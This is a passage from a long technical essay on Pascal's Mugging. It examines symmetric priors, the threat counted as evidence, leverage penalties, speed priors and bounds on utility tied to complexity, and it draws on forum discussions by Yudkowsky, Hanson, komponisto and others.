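Even if the two probabilities differ by only one part in a million, about 2^680 lives don't cancel. The bound on c stays the same as N grows, so it gives no reason to expect the much closer agreement that larger stakes would require.

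Yudkowsky replied that an AI with no wish for the probabilities to be equal would act on whatever difference it calculated. A commenter called Andrew objected that Yudkowsky was assuming without justification that the difference favoured paying. Yudkowsky answered, "Let the differential be negative. Same problem." An agent that found a negative difference would refuse to pay, which sounds sensible, but it would also sacrifice the Earth to avoid paying five dollars.

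### A prior that is exactly symmetric

Because the prior depends on the universal machine, one could choose a machine that makes the two probabilities exactly equal. Such a machine can be built from any universal machine by adding an extra bit to the front of every program. If the bit is 0, the new machine runs the rest of the program as usual, and if it is 1, the machine also swaps the results of paying and refusing. Every program for h then has a partner of the same length for h′. No hypothesis loses more than half its original weight, so the new prior is still universal.

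It is difficult to decide which payments to include when exchanging the results of paying and refusing. If all payments are included, past and future, experience soon breaks the symmetry. In the mirror image of our world, people get bread from a baker by refusing to pay, and anyone who has bought bread can rule that world out.

If the exchange covers only the next payment, both versions fit everything that has happened so far, so they remain equally probable. But the same would then apply to buying bread. However often a person had paid a baker and received a loaf, they would think refusing to pay was as likely to get them the next loaf as paying. Under such a prior, nobody could learn from experience what their next act would do.

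An ordinary complexity prior avoids this because a world that reverses its behaviour on one particular occasion takes extra bits to describe. If the exception takes 30 bits, that world has about a billionth of the weight of the regular one. This is negligible in everyday decisions but matters enormously when 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are at stake. The same extra bits that let people learn from experience therefore also prevent exact cancellation. One could impose symmetry only on hypotheses with vast stakes, but that would be a special rule of the kind jimrandomh described.

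Even exact symmetry doesn't guarantee a total of zero. If the gains and the losses each add up to infinity, as they can when utility is unbounded, the total depends on the order of addition. *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility*, a forum post, gives an example in which outcome n has a probability of 2^-n and a utility of (−2)^n/n. The products are −1, 1/2, −1/3, 1/4 and so on. Added in that order, they sum to about −0.69. If four positive terms follow each negative one, they sum to 0. Getting zero from a symmetric prior would therefore also require a rule that each hypothesis is added to its mirror image first.

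### The stranger's words as evidence

Suppose that h and h′ do start out equally probable. The stranger then says that he will kill N people unless he gets five dollars. If E stands for this statement, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | E) / P(h′ | E) = P(E | h) / P(E | h′).

If someone threatens to kill people unless he is given money, he might kill them after a refusal or after getting the money. These two hypotheses remain equally probable only if they make the threat equally likely.

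Nick Tarleton thought it very implausible that the threat was no evidence at all, though he allowed that it might be weak evidence. Yudkowsky answered that no evidence could be weak enough. Michael Vassar sided with McCabe, arguing that the two versions are equally complex and that the stranger's claims have no connection with the facts. SilasBarta, who had relied on the mirror image, conceded that the stranger's assertion seemed to refute the argument, since it adds at least a tiny amount of evidence to one side, which is enough when the stakes are this large.

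It is much more likely that the stranger has no powers at all, but this doesn't make the possible gains and losses from paying him offset each other. If he has none, paying him loses five dollars and has no effect on whether anyone outside our world lives or dies. A robber who claims to be holding a black hole generator is less likely to be able to carry out his threat than one with a pistol, but that doesn't make him more likely to attack people who pay than people who refuse.

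One commenter imagined a stranger who had made smaller threats before and had always kept his word. Another replied that if this man suddenly claimed to control other universes, he would be far more likely to have a brain disease that made him lie compulsively than to be telling the truth. The reply is surely right, but in the unlikely case that he does control other universes, his record is still some evidence that he would keep his word.

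The evidence could also favour refusing. Several commenters pointed out that giving in to such threats invites more of them. Most of these would be empty, but some might come from beings who could carry them out, so giving in could lead to as much harm as the original threat. Another commenter thought the most plausible version of the story was that the simulation's operators are testing how we calculate expected utility and will shut the simulation down if we fail. It isn't clear whether paying would pass that test.

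These possibilities make the sign of the difference uncertain, but that is no reason to think the difference is zero. They aren't exact opposites of the stranger's threat, so their probabilities and stakes would offset it exactly only by a remarkable coincidence.

### Whether a huge claim is more often a lie

Some commenters argued that the size of the claim itself makes it less believable. One of them, Clough, described how he would react to someone who demanded $5,000 and threatened to kill people. A threat to kill one person would worry him, and a threat to kill ten would worry him very slightly less. A threat to kill a thousand would worry him about ten times less, and he would ignore a threat to kill a million. He concluded that beyond some point, a threat's credibility falls faster than the harm rises.

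If that held for every number, probability and utility would cancel out in size, whether the utility was positive or negative. But Clough's examples only go up to a million, and they come from a world where no individual can easily kill a million people. Yudkowsky said he was willing to consider probabilities as small as Clough's rule required, but that nobody could get them from Solomonoff's prior.

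A commenter suggested that a being who really could destroy a large population would do better to exaggerate the number and ask for six or ten dollars, because the listener learns nothing from a number too large to check or imagine. Someone replied that this applies less well to 3↑↑↑3. A liar can pick any number, and 3↑↑↑3 is already large enough for any purpose, so someone who really could kill that many people might as well tell the truth.

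The same reply included a calculation in which the chance of the threat being true is only 1/√N. The expected number of deaths is then N × 1/√N, which is √N. For a threat against 10^100 people, that is still 10^50 deaths. So even if a listener becomes much more suspicious as N grows, the expected number of deaths can still rise.

The user Polymeron argued in 2010 that a higher number makes it more likely that someone is trying to manipulate you. This is plausible, because a manipulator can name a huge number for free. But Bayes' rule limits how much it can matter. The probability of h given the statement E is

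P(h | E) = P(h and E) / P(E),

and since P(E) is at most 1, the result can't be lower than P(h and E). That is the prior probability of a world in which the stranger has the power, makes the threat and means it. Even if every liar in the world were certain to say 3↑↑↑↑3, the probability couldn't fall below this figure.

Under a complexity prior, the probability that a being has the power to kill N people falls far more slowly than 1/N when N is a tower of exponents. Suspicion of liars could offset the stakes only if honest beings with that power became almost infinitely less likely to make threats as N grew, and facts about human liars don't show that this happens.

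### Averaging over very complex worlds

In a December 2011 forum post, *The Generalized Anti-Pascal Principle*, Jacob Cannell tries to show that very improbable futures can't affect a decision. He credits SilasBarta with an earlier form of the idea. Cannell's principle is that for any act and any utility function, the contribution of a set of futures to expected utility goes to zero as the probability of the set goes to zero.

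Cannell asks the reader to rank the possible futures by probability. At the top of the list, the stranger is joking, lying or crazy. Further down, we live in a simulation, but the stranger is still joking, lying or crazy. The futures in which his threat is real come so far down that the complexity penalty no longer excludes absurdly complicated worlds. In those worlds, the person might hand over five dollars and see the stranger turn into jellybeans, or a god might appear and grant infinite heaven or infinite hell. Cannell thinks that cause and effect break down among such worlds, so the good and bad results of any act average out to zero.

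Counting programs makes the argument more precise. Suppose a person's observations fill 1,000 bits. A program can account for them by printing those 1,000 bits and then another 100 arbitrary ones. There are 2^100 such programs, all of the same length. If their utilities lie between −1 and 1 and are effectively random, their average will typically be within about 2^-50 of the distribution's mean. This holds for every act, so no act has a noticeable advantage. Longer programs have more arbitrary bits, which brings the averages even closer together.

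The mirror-image argument works perfectly for programs that print one arbitrary string after the person pays and another after they refuse. Swapping the two strings in such a program produces another program of exactly the same length.

But the averages settle only if no single program can have too large an effect. Suppose one of the 2^100 programs assigns paying a utility of 2^65,536, while all the others assign it a utility between −1 and 1. The average utility of paying is then about 2^65,436. Adding one bit to the length of the programs doubles their number and so halves each program's share, but the largest utility among them can grow by far more than a factor of two. With an unbounded utility function, the average therefore keeps jumping to a value set by the most extreme program, and including more programs makes it less stable.

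Cannell's principle holds if the sum, over all futures, of probability times the absolute value of utility is finite. Any set of futures with a low enough total probability then contributes almost nothing to expected utility. Otherwise, the principle can fail. If the nth future has a probability of 2^-n and a utility of 4^n, it contributes 2^n, which grows as the future becomes less probable. Cannell claims that his principle holds for every utility function, but this assumes that the sum is finite, which it may not be if utility is unbounded.

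Cannell also places the stranger's threat too far down the list. He expects chaos to take over among programs about as long as the person's observations, because a program of that length can simply print them. A year of video at a million bits per second contains about 3 × 10^13 bits. Suppose an orderly world that produces this video takes ten million bits to describe, and the stranger's powers take another ten million. The resulting program is more than a million times shorter than one that prints the video. The threat therefore comes true in some worlds that are still orderly, where actions have regular effects and words have meanings.

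The post says that an ideal agent treats the stranger's words as "simply observations" and not as evidence. But under Bayes' rule, any observation is evidence if some hypotheses make it more likely than others do.

### When there is no evidence either way

The argument that gains and losses offset each other is more convincing when nobody has made a threat. One commenter thought the stranger's words had to count as evidence but still agreed with McCabe about QWERTYUIOP, because as far as anyone knows, typing it is as likely under the prior to save a universe as to destroy one.

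Yudkowsky doubted that the two probabilities would be exactly equal, since the hypotheses describe different scenarios. Another commenter suggested that even the thought of typing those letters might be evidence, because whoever runs the simulation could have put it in someone's mind. But someone who can't calculate the difference or tell which outcome it favours can reasonably treat a gain and an equal loss as equally likely. Their expected gain from typing the string is then zero, and they can decide whether to type it for ordinary reasons.

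This reasoning depends on the agent's ignorance, which gives it a strong motive to find out more. Suppose that typing the string leads to a gain of D or a loss of D, with equal probability. Typing it without knowing which has an expected gain of zero, but an agent that can find out first will type it only if it leads to a gain, so its expected gain is D/2. If D is 3↑↑↑↑3, even a minute chance of learning the answer seems worth almost any effort. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* similarly concluded that an agent might do best to devote substantial resources to searching for improbable events with enormous effects, even if nobody had threatened it.

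## Priors that penalise reach or running time

Promised gains and losses don't offset each other exactly, so anyone who wants to keep an unbounded utility function and still refuse the stranger needs a prior that makes the stranger's claim far less probable. De Blanc's theorem doesn't rule out penalties that depend on what a program does when it runs. One proposal, the leverage penalty, makes it improbable that any given person can decide the fate of many others. Another, the speed prior, makes programs less probable the longer they run.

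### One decider among many

The economist Robin Hanson suggested the leverage penalty on 21 October 2007, in a comment under *Pascal's Mugging*. Other commenters had proposed that worlds where many people get hurt are improbable. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such outcomes have a "low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect". A world with 3↑↑↑↑3 people might be quite probable, but hardly any of them could decide what happens to the others.

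Suppose a world has M people, and at most one other person decides the fate of each. If we add up the number of fates each person decides, we count nobody's fate twice, so the total is at most M. In a world of a million people, no more than ten can each decide the fate of 100,000. In general, at most a fraction 1/N of the population can decide the fate of N people or more. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the inhabitants therefore has a probability of at most 1/N of being in such a position. N times this probability is at most 1, so the low probability is enough to offset the number of people at stake.

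In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) named the penalty and loosened the assumptions behind it. He lets up to ten people share responsibility for an event, and up to ten events determine a person's fate. This raises the limit to 100/N, which makes no practical difference when N is 3↑↑↑3.

The argument needs a finite population. The essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that if there are infinitely many people, every one of them could affect a huge number of others. For example, if the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, person 1 could decide the fate of the next million people, person 2 the fate of the million after those, and so on forever. Everyone would then decide the fate of a million people, even though no one's fate is decided by more than one person. Yudkowsky replies that if problems arise only with infinity, infinity may be at fault.

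The leverage penalty also depends on only a few people deciding each person's fate. Suppose everyone in a world survives if an even number of them press a button, and everyone dies if the number is odd. Whatever the others do, each person's choice then decides the fate of the whole population. Nobody can tell whether pressing helps without knowing how the others will choose, so the expected effect may be zero. In that case, it is zero because the possible gains and losses offset each other, not because of the leverage penalty.

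A count of people doesn't cover Nick Tarleton's version of the puzzle either. In that version, the stranger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility, all of which he could inflict on one victim. Yudkowsky suggests counting causal nodes (the events that make up a world's chains of cause and effect) instead of people. This covers Tarleton's version if suffering that intense requires a correspondingly large number of events.

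### Sharing out a world's weight

A complexity prior may seem to include the leverage penalty already, because a hypothesis that predicts what a person will observe has to specify both a world and the person's address in it. Addresses for N people take at least log2 N bits on average, and that many extra bits divide a hypothesis's weight by N.

This works for a typical person but not for one whom a short rule can pick out, such as "the person who decides the most fates". Even in a world of 3↑↑↑3 people, such a rule might take only 100 bits. That person's position would then have the world's weight times 2^-100, and a factor of 2^-100 barely changes 3↑↑↑3.

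The leverage penalty therefore has to be an extra assumption, that every inhabitant of a world gets an equal share of its weight. A world W with M people has a total weight of 2^-K(W), so each position in it gets 2^-K(W)/M. If person i decides the fate of n_i people, W adds

2^-K(W) × (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_M)/M ≤ 2^-K(W)

to the expected number of people whose fate one decides. The weights of all worlds add up to at most 1, so the expected number over all worlds is at most 1. If no more than one unit of utility depends on each person, the sum converges. In the earlier family of hypotheses about towers of happy lives, the product for hypothesis k falls to 2^-300/k² when one person decides whether those lives exist.

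Yudkowsky shows why both factors are necessary. Suppose someone ignores complexity and gives a promise to save N lives a probability of exactly 1/N. Every promise then saves one life on average, so adding up promises of 3↑↑↑3 lives, 3↑↑↑3 + 1 lives and so on gives an infinite total. This person could also haggle the price down from five dollars to a penny by asking for a 500th as many lives, since that promise would be 500 times as probable and would also save one life on average.

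*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* nevertheless argues for a probability that falls exactly as fast as the reward grows. If it fell more slowly, the stranger could always name a reward large enough to justify paying him. If it fell faster, he could split a request for $20 into 2,000 requests for a penny and make each smaller promise seem disproportionately credible. But a probability that falls as 1/N leads to a similar inconsistency, as the haggling example shows. Hanson's counting argument avoids the problem of split promises because it applies to the total number of people who depend on someone, whether the stranger mentions them all at once or a few at a time.

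Yudkowsky wondered whether anything real could correspond to such a prior. He imagined that every computable universe exists, with an amount of reality that halves for each extra bit in its program, and that this amount is divided among the universe's causal nodes. He called the quantity "magical reality fluid" to remind himself how confused he was about it. The division loosely resembles quantum mechanics, where probability divides among branches while the total stays the same.

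Wei Dai proposed giving people less moral weight the harder they are to locate, which limits the total weight of a world's people to the prior probability of that world's program. In a comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, someone asked him whether adding a "very happy" person to a world of 100 "super happy" people would then make it worse. It would if everyone had an equal share of the weight, because the world's value would then be an average. The leverage penalty avoids this because it only changes the probability that one occupies a given position.

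### Evidence that could never be enough

A prior this severe may be impossible to overcome with evidence. In the main example in *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save a googolplex lives (10^(10^100)) for five dollars. The other person refuses, because the chance of being able to help so many people is about one in a googolplex. The stranger then tears open the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The other person now accepts that the stranger has extraordinary powers, but still doesn't believe that the stranger will save a googolplex lives.

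Raising a prior probability of 1/N to about even odds takes evidence that is about N times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If N is a googolplex, that is more than 10^100 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky assumes that a person takes in a megabit per second for a century, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit, and concludes that this evidence can favour a claim by at most 10^(10^26) to 1. His assumptions give a much lower limit of about 10^(4 × 10^16) to 1. Both limits are negligible compared with a googolplex, let alone 3↑↑↑3.

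The same prior would also lead us to reject well-supported scientific theories. In Yudkowsky's second example, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. A colleague works out that if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Everyone alive today would then have a small but real influence over whether those people exist. The colleague therefore concludes that the equations must be false, however well they fit the data.

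Smaller stakes do not cause this problem. If 10^50 future lives depend on one person, the penalty is 10^-50, and about 166 bits of evidence can overcome it. Yudkowsky works through a case in which the hundred billion humans who have ever lived decide the fate of 10^80 centuries of future life. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10^-68, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Looking around a room gives far more evidence than that, as long as few other beings have experiences like ours. Believing that one is among the 10,000 people who do most to protect that future requires only about 23 more bits.

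This also answers an objection in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, which says that a 1/N prior would initially give humanity only a one-in-trillions chance of affecting global warming, because so many future people are at stake. Overcoming trillion-to-one odds takes only about 40 bits of evidence, and there is plenty of evidence that we live early enough to affect those people.

The forum post *Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* rejects Yudkowsky's claim that evidence could never be enough. If only a very improbable event could produce some piece of evidence, that evidence is also very improbable, and seeing it should convince us that the event happened. Suppose a machine picks a whole number at random between 0 and 3↑↑↑↑3 and displays a 7. The chance of this was about 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3, yet anyone who saw the display would believe that the number is 7.

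A commenter replied that no observation can be that improbable, because random noise in the brain could produce the same experience. Someone who sees the 7 should be almost certain that they are mistaken about how the machine works. Bayes' rule supports the commenter. Let ε be the chance that a person's senses are delivering random bits. An observation E of m bits then has a probability of at least ε × 2^-m, so for a hypothesis h with a prior of 1/N,

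P(h | E) ≤ P(h)/P(E) ≤ 2^m/(ε × N).

A century of observation at a megabit per second gives about 3 × 10^15 bits, so 2^m has about 10^15 digits, while a googolplex has about 10^100. Unless ε is extremely small, h remains almost impossible whatever the person sees.

### Paying in proportion to the evidence

Another answer in the forum post was that random noise doesn't favour any particular act, so a tiny remaining probability can still decide what to do. Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times as likely if the stranger is telling the truth. The probability that he will save 3↑↑↑3 people then rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to about 10^9/3↑↑↑3. The expected number of lives saved is about a billion, so the person should pay. The result would be the same if the stranger had offered to save 3↑↑↑4 people, because it depends only on the strength of the evidence.

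Yudkowsky thought handing over the five dollars was less foolish than refusing, but he found it suspicious because the person believes the payment is almost certainly useless.

Yudkowsky himself would reconsider the prior. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 10^-100 and then sees evidence that favours it by 10^10 to 1. Bayes' rule gives 10^-90. Yudkowsky would instead suspect that the evidence was weaker than it looked or that 10^-100 was a mistake, because someone with well-calibrated probabilities should hardly ever see such strong evidence for a claim they considered so improbable.

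The stranger objects that Yudkowsky should then raise the probability now, since he can already imagine being convinced. Yudkowsky answers that only real evidence could show that he had miscalculated. He admits that this is incoherent by the strict rules of probability, but thinks that a mind with limited computing power can't avoid some incoherence. He doesn't say exactly when to abandon a prior, and he calls the whole problem "wide-open".

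### Whether the penalty is too convenient

A common objection to such priors is that people should decide what is true before they decide what to do. With these priors, the wish to avoid a bad decision seems to determine what one believes about the world, and the dark-energy example shows that those beliefs could be wrong about physics.

Hanson's argument offers a partial defence because it doesn't depend on utility. The same count would apply if people decided only the colour of one another's hats. Yudkowsky adds that in a world of 3↑↑↑3 people, a great many would hallucinate a torn sky and a generous stranger by chance. Even if the probability were one in 10^(10^17) per person, effectively 3↑↑↑3 people would still have the hallucination. Only a handful could really be in the position they seemed to occupy.

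Another defence compares the leverage penalty with the preference for simple hypotheses, since evidence can't justify either without circularity. If every sequence of 100 coin tosses were equally probable, 99 heads in a row would give no information about the next toss. People have to favour some patterns in advance to learn anything from experience, and defenders of the penalty argue that people need a similar assumption to make decisions at all.

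The comparison has limits, because nobody could predict the next toss or the next sunrise without a preference for simplicity, whereas most people predict and decide well without ever considering 3↑↑↑3 lives. The leverage penalty also requires people to treat themselves as randomly chosen inhabitants of a world, and Yudkowsky worried that this might have absurd consequences for other questions about their place in the universe.

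*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* tries to justify the penalty by the size of the stranger's world. One argument is that a world with n parts has a complexity of n, because a program has to keep track of every part. That confuses the memory a program uses with the length of its text. The paper also argues that someone who knows nothing about a quantity's scale should give size n a weight of 1/n, and that another factor of 1/n comes from the chance that such a world would simulate a universe of exactly our size. But even a weight of 1/n² isn't enough if the stakes are proportional to n, because the products are then 1/n and their sum diverges.

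A commenter on the post raised the more general problem that nobody can be certain the argument for a leverage penalty is correct. Suppose someone gives it a probability of 99.9% and gives the ordinary complexity prior the remaining 0.1%. The combined prior assigns the stranger's claim at least a thousandth of its original probability, which is still far too high, and the expected utility diverges again.

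The author answered that if one allows for a possible mistake about every scenario, the probabilities no longer add up to 1. That is true if one adds a fixed extra probability to each scenario, but a mixture of two priors still adds up to 1. Keeping expected utility finite requires giving the unpenalised prior no weight at all, which is hard to defend when the penalty itself is controversial.

### Counting time as well as length

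A running-time penalty doesn't depend on who decides what. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, written Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log2 t(p, x), over all programs p with output x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to produce x. A 100-bit program that runs for a million steps has a cost of about 120 bits. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the text.

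Jürgen Schmidhuber used the same idea for his speed prior in 2002. It comes from a procedure that runs programs in phases. In phase i, each program of up to i bits runs for 2^(i − |p|) steps, so a program gets twice as much time as one that is a bit longer. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that Schmidhuber's prior gives program p a weight of about 2^(−2|p|)/t, up to a constant factor. They propose a variant that counts length only once, with a weight of

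2^-|p|/t(p, x).

Under this variant, the total probability of all outputs that no program can produce within t steps is at most 1/t. Every program p for such an output takes more than t steps, so its weight is less than (2^-|p|)/t, and the terms 2^-|p| sum to at most 1.

The same division can make expected utility converge. Simulating N lives takes at least N steps, so it may be reasonable to assume that utility is at most c × t for some constant c. The probability of a program times its utility is then at most

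(2^-|p|/t) × (c × t) = c × 2^-|p|,

and the sum over all programs is at most c. A tower of exponents no longer helps the stranger, because a program that simulates that many lives has to run for at least that many steps.

For this to work, t has to cover the whole history that matters to the decision. The speed prior is designed for prediction, so it counts only the steps needed to produce the data x. A program could print everything a person has observed so far, then simulate 3↑↑↑3 lives without printing anything else. The formula would not count those later steps, although all the utility depends on them. Counting every step solves this, but it gives a world that runs forever a probability of zero.

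The convergence also fails if utility grows even slightly faster than running time. Suppose the hypotheses about towers of lives have running times t = 2↑↑k, and utility is t^1.01. Dividing by t leaves a factor of t^0.01. At k = 5, this factor is about 2^655 and the factor from the program's length is about 2^-305, so their product is about 2^350. At k = 6, the product is vastly larger. Someone who thinks value depends on relationships between pairs of people might have a utility function that grows as t², which makes the problem far worse.

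### Cheap fakes

A prior that favours fast programs also favours worlds with less detail, because they take less computation. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky asked whether he should then believe that the galaxies are "tiny lights on a painted backdrop", and whether the universe would more probably be a rough simulation of his own mind than real quantum physics.

Dividing by running time can strongly favour a fake sky over a real one. Suppose a full simulation of the universe takes 2^400 steps, while a simulation with a painted sky takes only 2^150 steps but needs 100 extra bits of instructions. Under a complexity prior, the real sky is 2^100 times as probable as the fake. Dividing by running time reduces the real sky's weight by a factor of 2^400 and the fake's by 2^150, so the fake becomes 2^150 times as probable. Telescope observations can't correct this if the painting produces the same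 images.

More data can put a full simulation at a greater disadvantage to a program that fakes the readings. Filan and colleagues prove that as a sequence gets longer, the influence of programs much slower than the fastest ones tends to zero. Suppose the fake needs about n steps to produce n readings, and the full simulation needs about n^4 because it must compute an expanding three-dimensional region. After a trillion readings, the full simulation's weight has fallen by a factor of 10^36, or about 120 bits, relative to the fake's.

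Simulating quantum physics takes much more computation. Describing 300 two-state particles in full can take 2^300 numbers, and known general methods of simulating them on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. If no method avoids this growth, simulating 10^80 particles would mean a penalty of around 10^80 bits. No human could collect enough evidence to overcome that penalty, so the speed prior creates the same difficulty for ordinary physics as the leverage penalty does for the stranger's claim.

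### How well speed priors predict

Speed priors do predict well when the data come from a fast process. Filan and colleagues consider sequences generated in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length n. When the process is deterministic, a predictor based on their variant of the speed prior makes a number of errors that grows only as log n. When the process involves chance, the predictor's expected errors exceed those of one that uses the true probabilities by at most order √(n log n). For a trillion bits, this is about six million extra errors, multiplied by a constant that depends on the process.

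Schmidhuber's original prior also makes only about log n errors on deterministic sequences that can be computed quickly. Whether it works when chance is involved remained an open question. Most sequences of n coin tosses have no description much shorter than n bits, and Schmidhuber's prior counts those bits twice. The proof for the variant therefore gives his prior an error limit that can grow in proportion to n, which is too weak to be useful. Filan and colleagues suspect that no better limit of this kind holds.

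Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both speed priors can be computed to any accuracy, but not quickly. The known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior. For the variant they take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time. If one could, a fast program could calculate which next bit had the lower probability under that prior and always output that bit. A predictor using the prior would then be wrong every time, although it should make only about log n errors in the first n bits of any sequence a fast program can output.

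These guarantees concern the data that a person sees. A world with a painted sky and a world with a real one can lead to equally good predictions, so successful prediction isn't evidence that the world that takes longer to compute is improbable. The guarantees also don't cover worlds that take exponential time to compute, which may include worlds with quantum physics.

### One flipped bit under each penalty

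The cube of 2^400 cell-steps shows how these priors treat a small intervention in a vast computation. As before, at most one unit of utility depends on each cell-step. A 60-bit rule can locate a flip that affects nearly all of them, and a 200-bit program can search for the best flip. In the earlier example of changing a program's text, a 10-bit address can turn two arrows into three. The table gives probability times utility in each case, assuming that the change depends on one person's choice and that the time penalty covers the whole run. It leaves out the length of the original program.

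| Change | Complexity alone | With a leverage penalty | With a time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip located by a 60-bit rule | 2^340 | at most 2^-60 | at most 2^-60 |
| Best flip, found by a 200-bit search | 2^200 | at most 2^-200 | at most 2^-600 |
| Two arrows become three | 3↑↑↑3/2^10 | at most 2^-10 | at most 2^-10 |

The search does especially badly under a time penalty because it has to run the cube's history once for each of 2^400 flips, which takes about 2^800 steps.

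The leverage penalty applies only to a flip that someone's choice controls. If the flip happens whatever anyone does, its probability relative to the unaltered world is still 2^-60. One can consider such a disaster fairly likely without changing any decision, because nobody can prevent it.

The time penalty lowers the probability of the whole cube about equally with or without the flip, because both versions run for about the same time. The flip located by a short rule therefore keeps a relative weight of about 2^-60. If someone had strong enough evidence that they lived in a world this large, and no fake that needed less computation could explain that evidence, they would be left with the original product of 2^340. The leverage penalty would still apply until they also had evidence, perhaps another 400 bits, that the flip depended on them.

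Changing two arrows to three is different, because the altered program runs vastly longer than the original. Evidence that the original program is running doesn't remove the time penalty on the change. No one could gather enough evidence to overcome a penalty of 1 in 3↑↑↑3, even if the person really had changed the program and 3↑↑↑3 lives were about to begin.

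## Limiting utility, or ignoring small probabilities

One can also make vast stakes count for less, rather than making them less probable. In *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, komponisto proposed that utility should grow only with the complexity of an outcome, not in proportion to the number of people in it. This generalises Michael Vassar's suggestion that any number of identical lives is worth the same as one. Nobody could create 3↑↑↑↑3 people who all differ from one another, so Vassar's view limits what the stranger can threaten to do to people. It doesn't cover Nick Tarleton's version, in which the stranger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility, but komponisto's proposal does. He noted that g, a commenter on *Pascal's Mugging*, had suggested essentially the same thing in 2007, but that nobody had taken it up.

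In the comments, komponisto gave a more exact version of the rule, in which an outcome with a utility of N must have a complexity of at least about N bits. Its probability is then at most about 2^-N. For N = 100, the product of probability and utility is at most about 8 × 10^-29, and this limit gets smaller as N grows. One commenter objected that bits and utility have different units. Another answered that the rule only requires utility to stay below some fixed multiple of complexity.

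komponisto also accepted a much looser version, put to him by the user jsteinhardt, in which utility can be at most a constant divided by the outcome's prior probability. An outcome worth 2^1000 units then needs only about 1,000 bits of complexity. Under the strict version it needs 2^1000 bits.

According to komponisto, the three options are to accept the mugging and pay, to bound utility by improbability, and to bound improbability by utility. He called the second scope insensitivity, because it means caring less than proportionally about large numbers, and the third wishful thinking, because it lets the stakes influence what one believes. He chose the second. Critics of the leverage penalty also object that it lets the stakes influence belief.

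The user wedrifid saw nothing wrong with the first option, reasoning that if a utility function favors spending everything on a tiny chance of something vast, then either the person wants to do that or the function doesn't describe their preferences.

### A utility function that no program can calculate

A utility function that obeys komponisto's rule must be either bounded or uncomputable. If it were computable and had no upper limit, Wei Dai's short search program would print an outcome worth at least 3↑↑↑↑3, but under the rule, such a simple outcome can't be worth that much. The same is true of the looser version of the rule.

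Wei Dai's argument fails because the limit on utility is uncomputable. But a commenter called this uncomputability a massive problem for the proposal, and an agent does need some way to evaluate outcomes. komponisto had pointed out that a complexity-based prior is uncomputable too. An agent can approximate both the prior and the limit. As it finds shorter programs for an outcome, its estimate of the outcome's probability rises and the limit on the outcome's utility falls.

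Replacing complexity with something a program can calculate brings the problem back. An agent might measure complexity by how far a file compressor can shrink a description. A short program can print the binary digits of π, but a compressor can't shrink them, so the agent would allow an outcome made of those digits a very high utility. More generally, a short program can search for the first description that the compressor fails to shrink below N bits. The agent could assign the outcome it describes a utility of N, while the outcome's probability depends only on the length of the search program.

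### Identical lives

If utility is proportional to complexity, extra copies of a life are worth almost nothing. Suppose one life takes a billion bits to describe. A program for a million identical lives needs the same billion bits, about 30 more for the number, and a short loop. The million lives are worth only about 0.000003% more than one. A million lives that differ in every detail could be worth nearly a million times as much as one.

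One commenter found this attractive because it seemed wrong for simple pleasures to have unlimited value. But on this view, rescuing the second of two identical people from torture would hardly matter, even though it would matter as much to that person as the first rescue did to the other.

komponisto's later wording is less extreme because it sets only a maximum. If each life is worth one unit, a billion identical lives can all count in full before they reach the limit of a billion units. The looser version allows about 2^(10^9) units, a number with some 300 million digits, so identical lives could count in full far beyond anything the known universe could hold.

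These limits are much lower if a short program can produce the whole world. In Yudkowsky's imagined universe, a 400-bit program generates countless civilisations. Under the strict version, that universe can't be worth more than about 400 units, even though a single planet in it might take a million bits to describe and so could be worth up to a million.

Wei Dai's button example tests this conflict between complexity and value. Pressing the button downgrades a random number X of the 3↑↑↑↑3 identical utopian planets, which makes things worse but adds roughly 10^100 bits of complexity. Wei Dai asked how much someone with komponisto's utility function would pay to press the button or to stop someone else from pressing it. If utility followed complexity, that person would pay to have it pressed.

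komponisto answered that utility is monotonic even though complexity isn't. Downgrading more planets is always worse, and complexity only limits how large the utility can be. This gives the right order but keeps the price low. The world before the button is pressed has a short description, and so does a world in which all the utopian planets have been downgraded. If one planet takes a trillion bits to describe, the strict version limits the utility of both worlds to about a trillion units in either direction. The world with X downgraded planets has to lie between them, so preventing the loss of X utopias can't be worth more than about two trillion units.

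The same reasoning applies to any number of identical good things, because there is always a larger number with a short description. Tromp's 51-bit program prints a number larger than Graham's number. Increasing the number of identical planets from one to 3↑↑↑↑3 therefore raises the maximum by only about 51 units plus a constant. In practice, this is close to a fixed upper bound.

The user jimrandomh pointed out that the rule doesn't fit every utility function. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible values identical paperclips as much as different ones, so it would still be vulnerable to the stranger's threat. Another commenter suggested making the rule a necessary condition for a friendly AI. JGWeissman objected that if people's true values break the rule, an AI that follows them isn't unfriendly. komponisto replied that people's true values must obey the rule, since people aren't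 inclined to pay the stranger. But their refusal is weak evidence for this rule, because they may refuse because they don't believe him or because their values have a fixed limit.

### Small products with an infinite sum

komponisto's rule limits the product of probability and utility for each outcome, but the sum of these products can still be infinite. Under the looser version, every outcome could be worth 1/p, where p is its probability. Each product is then 1, and the total is infinite. If utility is only the square root of 1/p, each product is √p, which shrinks towards zero as outcomes become less probable. The total is still infinite under Solomonoff's prior, because Tadaki proved that the sum of p^q over all finite strings diverges for any q between 0 and 1.

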